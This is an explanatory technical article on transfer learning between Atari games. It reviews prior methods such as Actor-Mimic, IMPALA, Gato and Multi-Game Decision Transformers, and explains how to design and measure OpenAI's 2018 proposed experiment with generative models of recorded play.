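# Transfer learning between Atari games through generative models of trained policies

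## The 2018 request and other ways of sharing learning between Atari games

Transfer learning uses what a model has learned on one task to get better results on another, or to get the same results sooner. Developers working on language and image processing routinely take a large network trained on general data and adapt it to a narrow task. Transfer learning has worked less consistently in video games. A network that plays one Atari game at a superhuman level is normally useless at another, and for years the standard practice was to train a new network for every game.

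In 2018 the AI company OpenAI published *Requests for Research 2.0*, a list of seven open problems with two solved warm-ups in front. The company intended the list as a way into the field for newcomers and as practice for people already in it, and it added that such work was a great way to get a job at OpenAI. Each problem carried a grade in stars, from one for the warm-ups to five for a program that solves olympiad inequality problems. "Transfer Learning Between Different Games via Generative Models" carried three, as did three others. The instructions, in paraphrase, were:

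1. Train 11 good policies for 11 Atari games, and record 10,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each from the policy for each game.
2. Fit a generative model, such as a Transformer, to the trajectories from 10 of the games.
3. Fine-tune that model on the 11th game.
4. Measure how much the pre-training on the 10 games was worth.

OpenAI also asked how large the model must be before pre-training helps, and how the size of the effect changes with 10 or 100 times less data from the eleventh game. The full recipe yields 10 million steps of play per game, so the model would pre-train on 100 million steps from the first ten games. The reduced datasets would leave 1 million or 100,000 steps for fine-tuning on the eleventh.

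### Games, policies and generative models

"Atari" means the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977 with more than 500 games. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) wrapped an emulator of the console in software that gives learning programs the same interface to every game. The program receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels in a palette of 128 colours, and returns one of 18 actions (nine joystick positions, with or without the button). The reward at each step is usually the change in the game's score. An episode runs from a reset until the game ends. This common format makes the suite convenient for transfer experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that the games have much content in common. For example, the same button fires a gun in Space Invaders and launches the ball in Breakout.

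Bellemare and colleagues also proposed tuning a method on a few training games, then testing it on games not used for tuning. They tuned on five games and tested on fifty others. One of their methods, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five and much worse on the other fifty. Their rule was for designing methods rather than training networks, but OpenAI's eleventh game serves the same purpose.

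A policy is a rule that chooses the next action from what the player has seen. In this field it is a trained network that usually gives a probability for each action instead of a single choice. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of frames, actions and rewards from play. Most good Atari policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a network plays and becomes more likely to take the actions that brought more reward.

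A generative model assigns probabilities to sequences and can produce new ones. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, does this one element at a time. For a sequence x₁, x₂, …, xₙ it computes

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of the next element given all the earlier ones. A mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier element counts towards the prediction. Training raises the probability of whatever actually came next in the data. In a language model the elements are fragments of words. In a trajectory they are pieces of frames, actions and rewards, so a model of whole trajectories has to capture both how the game reacts and how a good player behaves, and anyone who samples its actions has a policy. OpenAI did not specify which of these elements the model should predict, or in what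 unit to express the benefit.

Pre-training is training on the ten source games. Fine-tuning is further training of the same weights on data from the eleventh, held-out game. Measuring the benefit of pre-training requires a scratch baseline, which is the same model trained from random weights on the held-out game's data alone. Transfer is positive if the pre-trained model does better than this baseline and negative if it does worse. Negative transfer is common in Atari. Features learned on one game can be a worse starting point for another than random weights.

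### Reusing a trained network's weights

The idea of training on some Atari games and transferring the result to a new one was more than two years old when OpenAI posted its list. In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) started with one expert deep Q-network (DQN) per source game. A DQN estimates the total future reward for each possible action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. These estimates have very different scales in different games, so the researchers converted them into action probabilities and trained a single student network to match the probabilities of all the experts. They then removed the student's final layer and used the remaining weights as the starting point for an ordinary DQN, which learned a new game by trial and error, without an expert to copy.

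With 13 source games and seven new ones, transfer produced large gains in three of the new games. After 3 million frames of Breakout, the DQN with the student's weights scored 216, against 29 for a DQN with random weights. By 10 million frames the scores were 311 and 259, so the student's weights mostly sped up early learning. In Star Gunner, the student that helped was a second version, which had also learned to reproduce the experts' internal features. After 5 million frames, the DQN with its weights scored 36,070, against 1,508 for the DQN with random weights. Video Pinball scores also improved, but they varied so much between measurements that the exact ratio means little. Parisotto and colleagues estimated that transfer saved around 5 million frames of training in each of these three games, or about four days on a graphics card of the time.

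Results in the other four games were less encouraging. Pre-training helped a little at the start in Krull and Road Runner, but had no lasting benefit in Gopher. In Robotank, the pre-trained networks finished at about 23 points, while the randomly initialised one reached 34. The researchers' explanation is plausible but untested. They suggest that pre-training helped in Breakout and Video Pinball because the source games included Pong, whose ball and paddle resemble what a player must track in those two games, whereas Robotank is a first-person tank game unlike any of the sources.

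Two of their findings are relevant to OpenAI's questions. A larger student transferred more easily than a small one, which is weak evidence that model size matters. A student trained for too long on the source games transferred worse, probably because of overfitting, so the researchers stopped training at 4 million frames per game.

Another weakness of fine-tuning is that it overwrites the old features while it learns new ones. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) avoided this by training one network, or column, on a source game and then freezing it. For the next game, they added a new column, starting with random weights. Its layers received input from both columns, so it could use the old features or ignore them.

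The experiments used up to three source games (Pong, River Raid and Seaquest) and 12 other games as targets. The transfer score compares the average score throughout training with that of a single column trained only on the target game, so it reflects learning speed as well as the final result. Progressive networks gave positive transfer on 8 of the 12 targets and negative transfer on 2, while ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network gave positive transfer on only 5. The median transfer scores were closer, at 110% of the baseline for fine-tuning and 111% to 116% for progressive networks with two to four columns. Fine-tuning only the output layer, a common shortcut in image recognition, scored only 21%.

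The same researchers also built altered versions of Pong, with flipped, recoloured, noisy or zoomed screens, on which fine-tuning reached a median of 160% and progressive networks 169% or more. So the methods can exploit shared structure when it plainly exists, and the modest Atari figures probably reflect the games more than the methods. The analysis of failures also suggests this, since the worst transfer occurred when the new column relied entirely on the old visual features and learned none of its own. Rusu and colleagues suspect that borrowed features can help a network quickly reach a mediocre way of playing that it then fails to escape.

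In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (June 2026) examined how much of this depends on the learning algorithm, using three games. They trained an agent on one game for 10 million steps, replaced its output layer and trained it on another. They did this with both DQN and PPO, an algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly instead of deriving them from estimates of future reward. The figures below are average rewards at the end of training on the new game, across three random seeds.

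| Source game → new game | DQN, from scratch | DQN, pre-trained | PPO, from scratch | PPO, pre-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong → Breakout | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Breakout → Pong | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Breakout → Space Invaders | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
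| Pong → Space Invaders | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

DQN gained slightly in most pairs, while PPO mostly did not. With three runs per cell, many of these differences are within the noise, but DQN's drop from 11.78 to 5.89 when it went from Space Invaders to Pong clearly is not. Halvagal and colleagues explain the pattern through symmetry. In their analysis, DQN's internal features represent mirror-image situations similarly, while PPO's group situations by the action they call for. Mirror symmetry can carry over to a new game, but the axis in Pong is at right angles to the one in Space Invaders. This difference cannot fully explain the drop, because Breakout has the same axis as Space Invaders, yet transfer from Breakout did not hurt DQN on Pong. The ball and paddle that Breakout shares with Pong may have compensated. The researchers describe the link between symmetry and transfer as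 a correlation.

They also repeated the experiment with 200 million steps on the source game, with one run each, and transfer became neutral or negative. This fits the finding in *Actor-Mimic* that long source training hurts. It could be a problem for OpenAI's recipe if the weights of the "good" policies are transferred directly. Fitting a separate model to their recorded play might avoid this.

### Training one network on all the games

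Instead of carrying weights from game to game, researchers can train a single network on every game at once, in the hope that learning one game improves play on the others. This was too slow at first, because training on one game could already take days. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) made training faster by separating play from learning.

In IMPALA, many actors play in parallel, each with its own copy of a game. An actor fetches the latest network weights, plays a fixed number of steps, and sends those steps to a queue together with the probabilities its policy gave to the actions. A central learner takes batches from the queue, updates the network on a graphics processor, and makes the new weights available. The actors and the learner don't wait for one another, and the largest set-up processed 250,000 frames per second.

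The price is stale data. By the time the learner processes a trajectory, it has usually updated the policy several times, so the actions came from an older policy (μ) than the one being improved (π). IMPALA corrects for this with a method called V-trace. The network has a second output, V(x), which estimates the future reward from situation x, and V-trace computes the target for that estimate at step s from the n steps that followed:

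v(s) = V(xₛ) + Σ γᵗ⁻ˢ · (cₛ · … · cₜ₋₁) · ρₜ · [rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)], summed over t = s, …, s + n − 1

The square bracket measures how much better step t turned out than the network had estimated, where r is the reward and γ, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. In the experiments, the correcting weights ρ and c both equal π(a|x)/μ(a|x), the ratio of the new to the old probability of the recorded action, capped at 1. If the current policy would take that action half as often as the old one did, the step counts half as much. The cap stops a few unlikely actions from dominating the update. The policy update also uses the weight ρ. On one laser-tag task, the average return was 31.3 with V-trace and 5.0 with no correction.

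Espeholt and colleagues trained one IMPALA network on 57 Atari games by assigning different games to different actors. Training used 200 million frames per game, 11.4 billion in all. The network's median human-normalised score was 59.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a reference human is 100%. IMPALA agents trained on one game each did far better. The deep single-game agents had a mean score of 957.6%, compared with 176.9% for the joint network. The benchmark site Wizwand lists an Atari-57 median of 191.8% from the paper, which can only be for single-game agents.

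The loss varied by game. In Breakout the joint agent scored 36 against 787 for the single-game agent, but in Enduro and Freeway the joint agent reached 971 and 21 while the single-game agents scored zero. Training on the other games may have produced these gains, but the difference in learning settings could also explain them. The joint agent's settings were tuned during training, across a population of 24 copies, while the single-game agents' settings were fixed.

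On DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a 3D world, the joint agent did better than separate agents, the opposite of the Atari result. It averaged 49.4% of human performance, with each task capped at 100%, while the 30 separate agents averaged 44.5%. Part of this gap also comes from tuning, because the joint agent scored 46.5% without the population method. Still, it beat the separate agents on 19 of the 30 tasks and lost on 8, with large gains on tasks that involve following written instructions. The results probably differ from Atari because all DMLab-30 tasks share a first-person view and the same physics, so learning to see and move in one helps in the others.

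Some of the Atari shortfall came from differences in reward size and frequency, and had little to do with the content of the games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) observed that games with large or frequent rewards produce large updates and so dominate training. IMPALA already clipped rewards to a narrow range, but clipping doesn't change how often they arrive. PopArt keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the returns in each game and rescales the updates accordingly. This raised the same architecture's median score from 59.7% to 110.7% with clipped rewards, and from 0.3% to 107.0% with unclipped rewards. The joint agent still remained well below the single-game median.

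A more recent attempt narrows the gap but doesn't establish why it narrowed. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained UniZero, an existing agent that plans using a learned world model (a network that predicts the consequences of actions), on eight Atari games together. It mastered Pong, but its Seaquest score rose and then collapsed. During the collapse, a growing share of the network's units stopped responding to any input. The researchers attribute this to conflicting updates, since a change that improves one game can directly worsen another, and training ends up favouring the easy games. Their own design, ScaleZero, sends each input through a few of many specialised sub-networks so that different games interfere less.

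One ScaleZero agent trained on 26 Atari games reached a mean of 39% of human performance and a median of 16%. Twenty-six separate UniZero agents reached 38% and 21%, and one UniZero agent trained on all the games reached 31% and 16%. Pu and colleagues interpret ScaleZero's higher mean as a sign of positive transfer, but the comparison does not support that because ScaleZero also has a different architecture from the separate agents. Joint training lowered both the mean and the median in the two UniZero results, where the architecture was the same.

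### What these experiments leave unanswered

None of this work measures what OpenAI asked for. Actor-Mimic comes closest, since it trains on a set of games and then tests on a new one against a baseline trained from scratch. But its student learns which action an expert would choose, and it doesn't fit a generative model to trajectories. The network also collects its own experience on the new game, so there is no fixed amount of recorded play to cut by a factor of 10 or 100, which makes OpenAI's question about data hard to pose. The same is true of progressive networks and the 2026 experiments.

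The joint-training experiments on Atari have no held-out game. IMPALA, PopArt and ScaleZero measure how well one network can play the games it trained on, which depends on the network's capacity and on interference between games. A network could do well on all 57 games and still be no better than random weights as a starting point for learning a 58th. ScaleZero's predictive model forecasts compressed internal states for planning, and it learns from the agent's own ongoing play rather than from fixed recordings of trained policies. Large-scale training of Transformers on recorded Atari play came in 2022, with Gato and Multi-Game Decision Transformers.

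## How to run the experiment and measure the benefit

OpenAI's four steps leave most of the design open, including the choice of games and the unit of measurement. Each choice can change the size of the measured effect, and the choice of games can also reverse its sign.

### Choosing the games

Each game needs a policy that plays it well, because recordings of near-random play contain little worth imitating. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) selected 46 games in which a DQN clearly beat random play. They trained on 41 and held out five of various types: two maze games (Alien and Ms. Pac-Man), a ball game (Pong), a vertical shooter (Space Invaders) and a horizontal shooter (Star Gunner).

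Positive transfer is more likely between similar games, but it is weaker evidence of transfer in general. A gain from Pong to Breakout, for example, may only reflect their shared ball and paddle. A varied set of games is a harder test, and it is most informative when some held-out games are closely related to a source game and others are not.

One held-out game is too few in either case. Halvagal and colleagues found that pre-training a DQN on Space Invaders helped in Breakout but hurt in Pong, so the conclusion from a single target game would have depended on which one they chose. The benefit can also vary within a game. In tests of *NitroGen* (2026), a general game-playing model, pre-training improved results in a held-out 3D role-playing game by 52% on combat tasks and 25% on navigation, but by only 5% on tasks specific to that game.

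An experimenter with 11 games can hold out each one in turn and pre-train a model on the other ten. This needs no new recordings, but it takes 11 pre-training runs for every model size. Recording a few extra games often takes less compute, because one pre-trained model can then be used for every test.

If recording time is limited, recording more games is probably better than recording more play per game. The evidence comes from outside Atari. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) pre-trained models to predict the next frame, then adapted them to new games with 1,000 steps of human play. Models pre-trained on two recordings from each of 20 games predicted 34.0% of frames exactly, compared with 29.2% for models pre-trained on a similar amount of data from four games, using all their recordings. The study used one pre-training seed and five held-out games, so this evidence is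 only suggestive.

### Recording the play

The console draws 60 frames a second and agents usually repeat each action for four frames, so a policy makes 15 decisions a second. At that rate, OpenAI's 10 million steps per game take about 185 hours of play. Cutting the data by factors of 10 and 100 leaves about 18.5 and 1.85 hours.

A 1,000-step recording covers only 67 seconds. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that better play makes episodes longer in many games. If every recording starts at a reset, the recordings may miss the later levels that a good policy reaches. Playing full episodes and cutting 1,000-step pieces from random positions is safer. If the model uses future score, the researcher should calculate that score before cutting, or the model will treat the end of each piece as the end of the game.

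The second problem is that the emulator is almost fully deterministic, so the same actions from the same start lead to the same result. A policy that always takes its top-ranked action would produce 10,000 identical recordings. Sampling actions would add variety, but many openings would still be near-duplicates. The dataset would then contain less information than expected for its size, and a test recording could be almost a copy of a training recording.

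Machado and colleagues recommend "sticky" actions. If the policy chooses action a, the emulator executes

Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, or the previously executed action with probability ς

where ς is 0.25. The draw happens on every frame, so the old action lasts through all four frames of a decision only 0.25⁴ of the time, or about 0.4%. This barely affects a policy that reacts to the screen, but it ruins one that replays a memorised sequence. In Asterix, a memorising algorithm called the Brute fell from 6,909 points to 308 with sticky actions, while DQN only fell from 3,501 to 3,123. A common alternative, waiting for a random number of frames at the start, leaves the rest of the game deterministic and has no effect at all in Freeway.

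The researcher must also decide how good the recorded play should be. OpenAI asked for good policies, which suggests using only expert play. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *A Generalist Agent*. They trained Gato, one network for games, text and robots, only on episodes that scored at least 80% of what the expert could sustain.

The alternative is to use play from all stages of training, usually from the DQN-Replay dataset, which holds 50 million steps from each of five DQN training runs per game. Researchers who want expert play from it often take the last 20% of each run. Lee and colleagues used two full runs per game, arguing that weak play is more varied and lets the model learn what poor decisions lead to. However, a model that simply imitates mixed play will play at a mixed level, so the experiment also needs a way to make the model produce good play.

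### Turning frames into tokens

A Transformer reads a sequence of tokens, so each frame has to become a short list of tokens. Lee and colleagues shrank each frame to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels and cut it into a 6-by-6 grid of patches, each 14 pixels square. A learned linear map turns each patch into one token. The 36 patch tokens, plus one token each for return, action and reward, make 39 tokens per step.

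At 39 tokens per step, the 100 million steps from the ten source games give 3.9 billion tokens. The held-out game adds 390 million tokens at full size, 39 million at one-tenth and 3.9 million at one-hundredth. Lee and colleagues had 41 times as much pre-training data, 4.1 billion steps or about 160 billion tokens. The 110 million frames in OpenAI's version would still fill about 776 gigabytes if stored uncompressed at this size.

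In practice, a "generative model of trajectories" usually models very short windows, because a whole 1,000-step trajectory is 39,000 tokens long, far more than these models can take as input at once. Lee and colleagues gave their model four steps at a time, or 156 tokens, which cover about a quarter of a second of play. That is enough to show which way a ball is moving, but not what happened a minute ago.

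Patches work as input but not as prediction targets, because a patch has no fixed list of possible values for the model to assign probabilities to. *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) therefore trained a separate network to compress each frame into 36 codes from a vocabulary of 2,048, and to rebuild the frame from them. The Transformer could then predict the next frame code by code, as a language model predicts words.

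### What the model should predict

In the formulas below, hₜ is everything the model has seen up to and including the frame at step t. The simplest target is the action alone, which is behavioural cloning:

L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | hₜ)

The loss L is small when the model gives high probability to the recorded actions. Reed and colleagues computed it with a mask that multiplies each token's loss by 1 for action and text tokens and by 0 for image tokens.

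Lee and colleagues added the return Rₜ, which is the total reward still to come, and the immediate reward rₜ:

L = −Σₜ [log p(Rₜ | hₜ) + log p(aₜ | hₜ, Rₜ) + log p(rₜ | hₜ, Rₜ, aₜ)]

The action now depends on the return, so the model learns how play that leads to a high score differs from play that leads to a low one.

A model can also predict the next frame. If z₁, …, z₃₆ are the codes of that frame and dₜ records whether the game ended, the loss is

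L = −Σₜ [log p(aₜ | hₜ) + log p(rₜ | hₜ, aₜ) + log p(dₜ | hₜ, aₜ) + (1/36) Σₖ log p(zₖ | hₜ, aₜ, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁)]

Cheng and colleagues used the last three terms. Their model chooses actions by estimating future reward rather than by imitation, so the action term is added to fit OpenAI's request. Dividing by 36 keeps the frame codes from outweighing the other terms, though a strict log-likelihood would omit the division.

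Predicting frames comes closest to what OpenAI described, because it models the game as well as the player. It also gives the model much more to learn from, with 3.6 billion frame codes across the ten source games compared with 100 million actions. But much of that data describes scenery, which may be useless in another game. Lee and colleagues chose not to predict frames, partly because generating images takes extra model capacity.

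Frame prediction has another weakness when a model plans by simulating play. *MHWA* (2026), which presents a world model for several Atari games, explains that small errors accumulate once the model continues from its own predicted frames. This doesn't affect a model that only chooses the next action, because the emulator supplies a real frame at every step.

### Asking for expert play

A model trained on mixed play with returns can play well if it gets a high target return. Setting one by hand is awkward, because a good score in one game is impossible in another. Lee and colleagues let the model propose the target itself. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a return R given expert play is proportional to P(R) · P(expert | R). They assume that the second factor grows exponentially with the return, as exp(κR). In logarithms, the model then samples returns from

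log P(R) + κR

where P(R) is its own forecast and κ sets how strongly to favour high returns. In practice they rescale R to run from 0 to 1 over the range −20 to 100 and set κ to 10.

Suppose the model assigns a return of 80 one-hundredth the probability of a return of 20. The bonus for 80 is larger by 10 × 60/120 = 5, which multiplies its odds relative to 20 by e⁵, or about 148, making it about 1.5 times as likely. A return that began a millionth as likely as 20 would still be very unlikely, so the target stays plausible. The model samples a return this way, then samples an action that fits it, and repeats both steps for each new frame.

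With recordings from a single good policy, this adds little. The returns then differ mostly through luck and how much of the episode remains.

### Fine-tuning and the scratch baseline

The scratch baseline should have the same architecture, training target, recordings and tuning effort as the pre-trained model, and differ only in its starting weights. Training length is harder to match because a pre-trained model usually needs fewer updates, so giving both models the same number can stop the scratch model too early. *NitroGen* gave both models the same amount of computation, while Cheng and colleagues gave the scratch model ten times as many updates. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) trained each model until it stopped improving on held-out data, which is the fairest choice if the question is about data rather than computation.

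The smaller datasets should consist of whole trajectories, first 1,000 of the original 10,000 and then 100 of those 1,000. Lee et al. and Cheng et al. instead sampled their fine-tuning data uniformly from a much larger record. A sample of 100,000 steps scattered over many hours covers more situations than 100 continuous recordings do.

Answering OpenAI's question about model size requires running the whole comparison at several sizes, such as the 10, 40 and 200 million parameters that Lee and colleagues used. As Hernandez and colleagues found with computer code, when the amount of data is fixed, making a model larger eventually stops helping if it is trained from scratch but continues to help if it is pre-trained. The gap at equal size can therefore grow simply because the large scratch model is too big for its data. Someone who only wants the best player should also compare the pre-trained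 model with the best scratch model of any size.

Testing every combination of three data sizes, three model sizes, five held-out games, five seeds and two starting points takes 450 fine-tuning runs. Repeating only the fine-tuning also misses the variation between pre-training runs, but repeating the pre-training takes a lot of compute. The largest model of Lee and colleagues took eight days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and they trained it once.

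Reed and colleagues pre-trained a version of Gato on text and images, without any games or robotics. If there is budget left, a similar model would be a useful extra control. Comparing it with a model pre-trained on games can separate what the model learned from the games from the general benefit of pre-training on any data.

### Likelihood and game score

The measure that is easier to compute is held-out log-likelihood, the average log-probability that the model assigns to recordings of the new game that were left out of its training data. It needs no emulator and varies little between runs, but it is only comparable between models that predict the same tokens.

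A gain in likelihood may not raise the game score. In Breakout, most actions hardly matter while the ball is moving away, but one mistake as it reaches the paddle loses a life. The average likelihood gives every action equal weight. Mistakes also lead to positions that are missing from the expert recordings, where the model's next prediction is likely to be worse. If the model predicts frames as well as actions, better predictions of the background can raise the total likelihood without improving any action. Researchers should therefore report the likelihood of actions separately and also have the model play the game to measure its score.

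Raw scores have different scales in different games, so the usual practice is to normalise them:

human-normalised score = (score − random score) / (human score − random score)

DQN-normalised score = (score − random score) / (best DQN score − random score)

For Pong, Cheng and colleagues list scores of −20.7 for random play and 19.5 for DQN, so a drawn game (0 points) has a DQN-normalised score of 20.7/40.2, or 51%. For OpenAI's experiment, the score of the policy that made the recordings is also a sensible reference. If the scratch model already matches that policy with 100 trajectories, pre-training can improve almost nothing in that game.

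Normalising doesn't remove every distortion. Most rewards in Zaxxon are around 100 points, but one is nearly 5,000. Cheng and colleagues' middle-sized model collected it in 1 of 16 episodes and their largest in 7, so the largest model appeared to have suddenly gained a new ability.

To combine games, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean. Put the n normalised scores from all games and seeds in order, x₁ to xₙ, and average the middle half:

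IQM = (2/n) · (xₙ/₄₊₁ + … + x₃ₙ/₄), for n divisible by 4

The interquartile mean (IQM) sorts the n scores and averages those from position n/4 + 1 to position 3n/4. With five games and four seeds there are 20 scores, so the IQM drops the lowest five and the highest five and averages the other ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it because a few unusually high runs can inflate an ordinary Atari mean. But if pre-training badly hurts performance on one of the five games, all four of that game's runs can fall among the dropped scores, so the results for each game need to appear next to the IQM.

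Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the runs at random within each game, with replacement, and recalculates the IQM. The middle 95% of these IQMs form the interval. They tested the method on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows 100,000 steps per game, the same as OpenAI's smallest dataset. The intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The intervals cover only uncertainty about the runs, so a different choice of games could still change the result.

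### The data multiplier

A score difference doesn't say how much recording pre-training saves. Hernandez and colleagues express the benefit in units of data. If a model fine-tuned on D_F units does as well as a scratch model of the same size trained on D_F + D_T units, then

data multiplier = (D_F + D_T) / D_F

They measured this with prediction loss, for models pre-trained on English text and fine-tuned on Python code, but the same definition works with game scores. The following numbers are invented:

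| Steps from the new game | Scratch score | Pre-trained score | Steps the scratch model needs to match | Data multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 20 | 60 | 2.15 million | 21.5 |
| 1 million | 50 | 70 | 4.64 million | 4.6 |
| 10 million | 80 | 78 | 8.58 million | 0.86 |

The values in the fourth column come from interpolating between the scratch scores, with steps on a logarithmic scale. A score of 60 is a third of the way from 50 to 80, so it corresponds to 10^(6 + 1/3) steps, or 2.15 million. Three points make a rough curve, and runs at 300,000 and 3 million steps would improve it. If the pre-trained model beats the scratch model's 10-million-step score, the data give only a lower limit for the multiplier.

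Hernandez and colleagues found that the multiplier falls as data grows. In their fit for small datasets, D_T grows with D_F to the power 0.18, so cutting the fine-tuning data by a factor of 10 raises the multiplier about 6.6-fold. It is unknown whether Atari follows the same curve. They also saw multipliers below 1 when small models had plenty of data, and suggest that pre-training can leave weights hard to adapt, so a negative result at full data is not necessarily due to a bug.

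### How the test goes wrong

The baseline may differ from the fine-tuned model in more than its starting weights. Lee and colleagues compared their fine-tuned Transformer with a model trained from scratch with a different architecture and learning method, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of pre-training on the Transformer. A simple check is to run the complete fine-tuning procedure on a model with zero steps of pre-training. If that model beats the scratch baseline, something other than pre-training is producing the gain.

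The held-out game can also leak into the preparation. The frame compressor may have trained on all 11 games, or the researchers may have chosen their settings by watching results on the held-out game. Machado and colleagues advise choosing settings on the training games only. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* reports that its adaptation recipe was developed while looking at the held-out games. If recordings of the held-out game leak into training, the model usually does well on that game before any fine-tuning. In that paper, no model predicted more than 3% of frames exactly at that stage. Leaked settings are harder to detect, but the measured advantage shrinks on another game that nobody looked at until the settings were final.

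A gain measured with only one seed may come from luck rather than transfer. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on Atari 100k. In published medians from five runs, one of these algorithms, OTR, had scored higher than another, DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. If five runs can rank two algorithms wrongly, a single run is weak evidence of a moderate effect. A gain that shrinks or disappears when the researcher repeats the training with new seeds is a sign of luck.

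Tuning the scratch model too little is probably the easiest mistake to make, because researchers naturally focus on the pre-trained one. Signs of this are that the scratch model's score is still rising when training stops, or jumps with a different learning rate. Very small datasets need particular care, as Hernandez and colleagues report that on theirs, training ended before the learning rate had finished its planned warm-up, which could have distorted the comparison. Trying the same number of settings for both models at each data size reduces the risk of a distorted comparison. Choosing the final version of each model by the same rule also helps, since using the best-scoring snapshot for one and the last snapshot for the other can create a gain by itself.

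## Results from models that predict actions

*Transferring Knowledge for Reinforcement Learning Domains via Generative Models* (Jurcenko, 2022), a master's thesis at Vilnius University, reports the experiment closest to OpenAI's recipe, which is also the smallest. Jurcenko pre-trained a Transformer on play from up to 19 Atari games and fine-tuned it on a single game. The thesis doesn't cite OpenAI's request, although its title and design are very similar to the request's.

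The model was a Decision Transformer, which predicts each action from recent frames and actions and a target for the future score. Each run used 500,000 steps from the DQN-Replay dataset, or about nine hours of play. OpenAI's two reduced datasets have 1 million and 100,000 steps, so this amount falls between them.

### From Pong to Breakout, then from up to 19 games

The first experiment tested transfer from Pong to Breakout. The scores below are means with standard deviations, from three seeds and ten test episodes per evaluation.

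| Model | Pre-training | Breakout score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default, 6 layers | None | 44.7 ± 12.8 |
| 6 layers, lower learning rate | None | 47.3 ± 13.3 |
| 12 layers, lower learning rate | None | 59.2 ± 18.5 |
| 12 layers, lower learning rate | 1 epoch, 20% Pong | 48.2 ± 16.1 |
| 12 layers, lower learning rate | 2 epochs, 20% Pong | 47.4 ± 16.1 |
| 12 layers, lower learning rate | 3 epochs, 20% Pong | 40.6 ± 13.2 |
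| 12 layers, lower learning rate | 2 epochs, 10% Pong | 62.4 ± 22.8 |

Jurcenko reports an improvement from 44.7 to 62.4, but the two models differ in depth and learning rate as well as pre-training. The right baseline is the 12-layer model without pre-training, which scored 59.2. More than four-fifths of the reported gain therefore came from the change of model. The remaining 3 points are much smaller than the standard deviations of around 20, and they come from the best of four pre-trained runs. The other three scored at least 11 points below the baseline.

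Jurcenko describes the best split as 10% of observations from the foreign game and 90% from the target, Breakout, so the pre-training apparently included a lot of Breakout. Even a clear gain could then have come from extra practice on Breakout rather than from transfer.

The second experiment added source games one at a time, roughly in alphabetical order, up to 19. None of these sets raised the mean Breakout score above the baseline, though some produced higher best scores. Breakout was the ninth game added, so only the sets of eight or fewer games test transfer to a new game.

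With Pong as the target, pre-training on eight games gave a worse start than no pre-training, and the model did not overtake the baseline within 100 epochs. Pre-training on four of those games gave a better start in a shorter run. The additional games may have hurt performance, but the training procedure could also be the cause. Jurcenko used one desktop computer with 32 GB of memory and seems to have trained on the games in sequence to save space. A model trained this way can forget early games while learning later ones. OpenAI's method fits one model to all ten games, which normally means mixing them during training.

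Pre-training on a single game looked better. Ms. Pac-Man was the best source for Breakout and added about 20 points. Jurcenko suggests that the two games share sideways movement and square shapes. But similarity can't explain why Ms. Pac-Man also beat Breakout itself as a source. The best of 19 noisy results will also usually look good by chance. For Q*bert, the second target, Jurcenko names Space Invaders as the best source in one place and Asteroids in another. The thesis shows that one person with a desktop computer can run this kind of experiment, but it provides little evidence of positive transfer.

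### Fine-tuning on Boxing

Reed and colleagues worked at a far larger scale and used a proper baseline trained from scratch. Their full Gato model has 1.18 billion parameters and learned 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games. A model of the same size trained only on 51 Atari games did so in 44, so the other tasks probably left too little capacity for Atari.

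To test transfer, the researchers held out four tasks, including the Atari game Boxing, which shows the fight from above. They used a smaller, 364-million-parameter version of Gato to save compute, and compared four starting points: no pre-training, pre-training on all the other data, pre-training on only the other Atari games, and pre-training on only text and images.

They also varied the amount of fine-tuning data. They drew 1,000 episodes at random from the 2,000 highest-scoring Boxing episodes, then cut this set to 100, 10, 5, 3 and 1. They did this three times to reduce the effect of chance. A Boxing match lasts at most two minutes, or about 1,800 decisions, so the largest set held up to 1.8 million steps and the 100-episode set up to 180,000. The range therefore covers the sizes of both of OpenAI's reduced datasets and extends far below them.

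Reed and colleagues observed no benefit from pre-training. The model with random initial weights seemed to work better than all three pre-trained ones.

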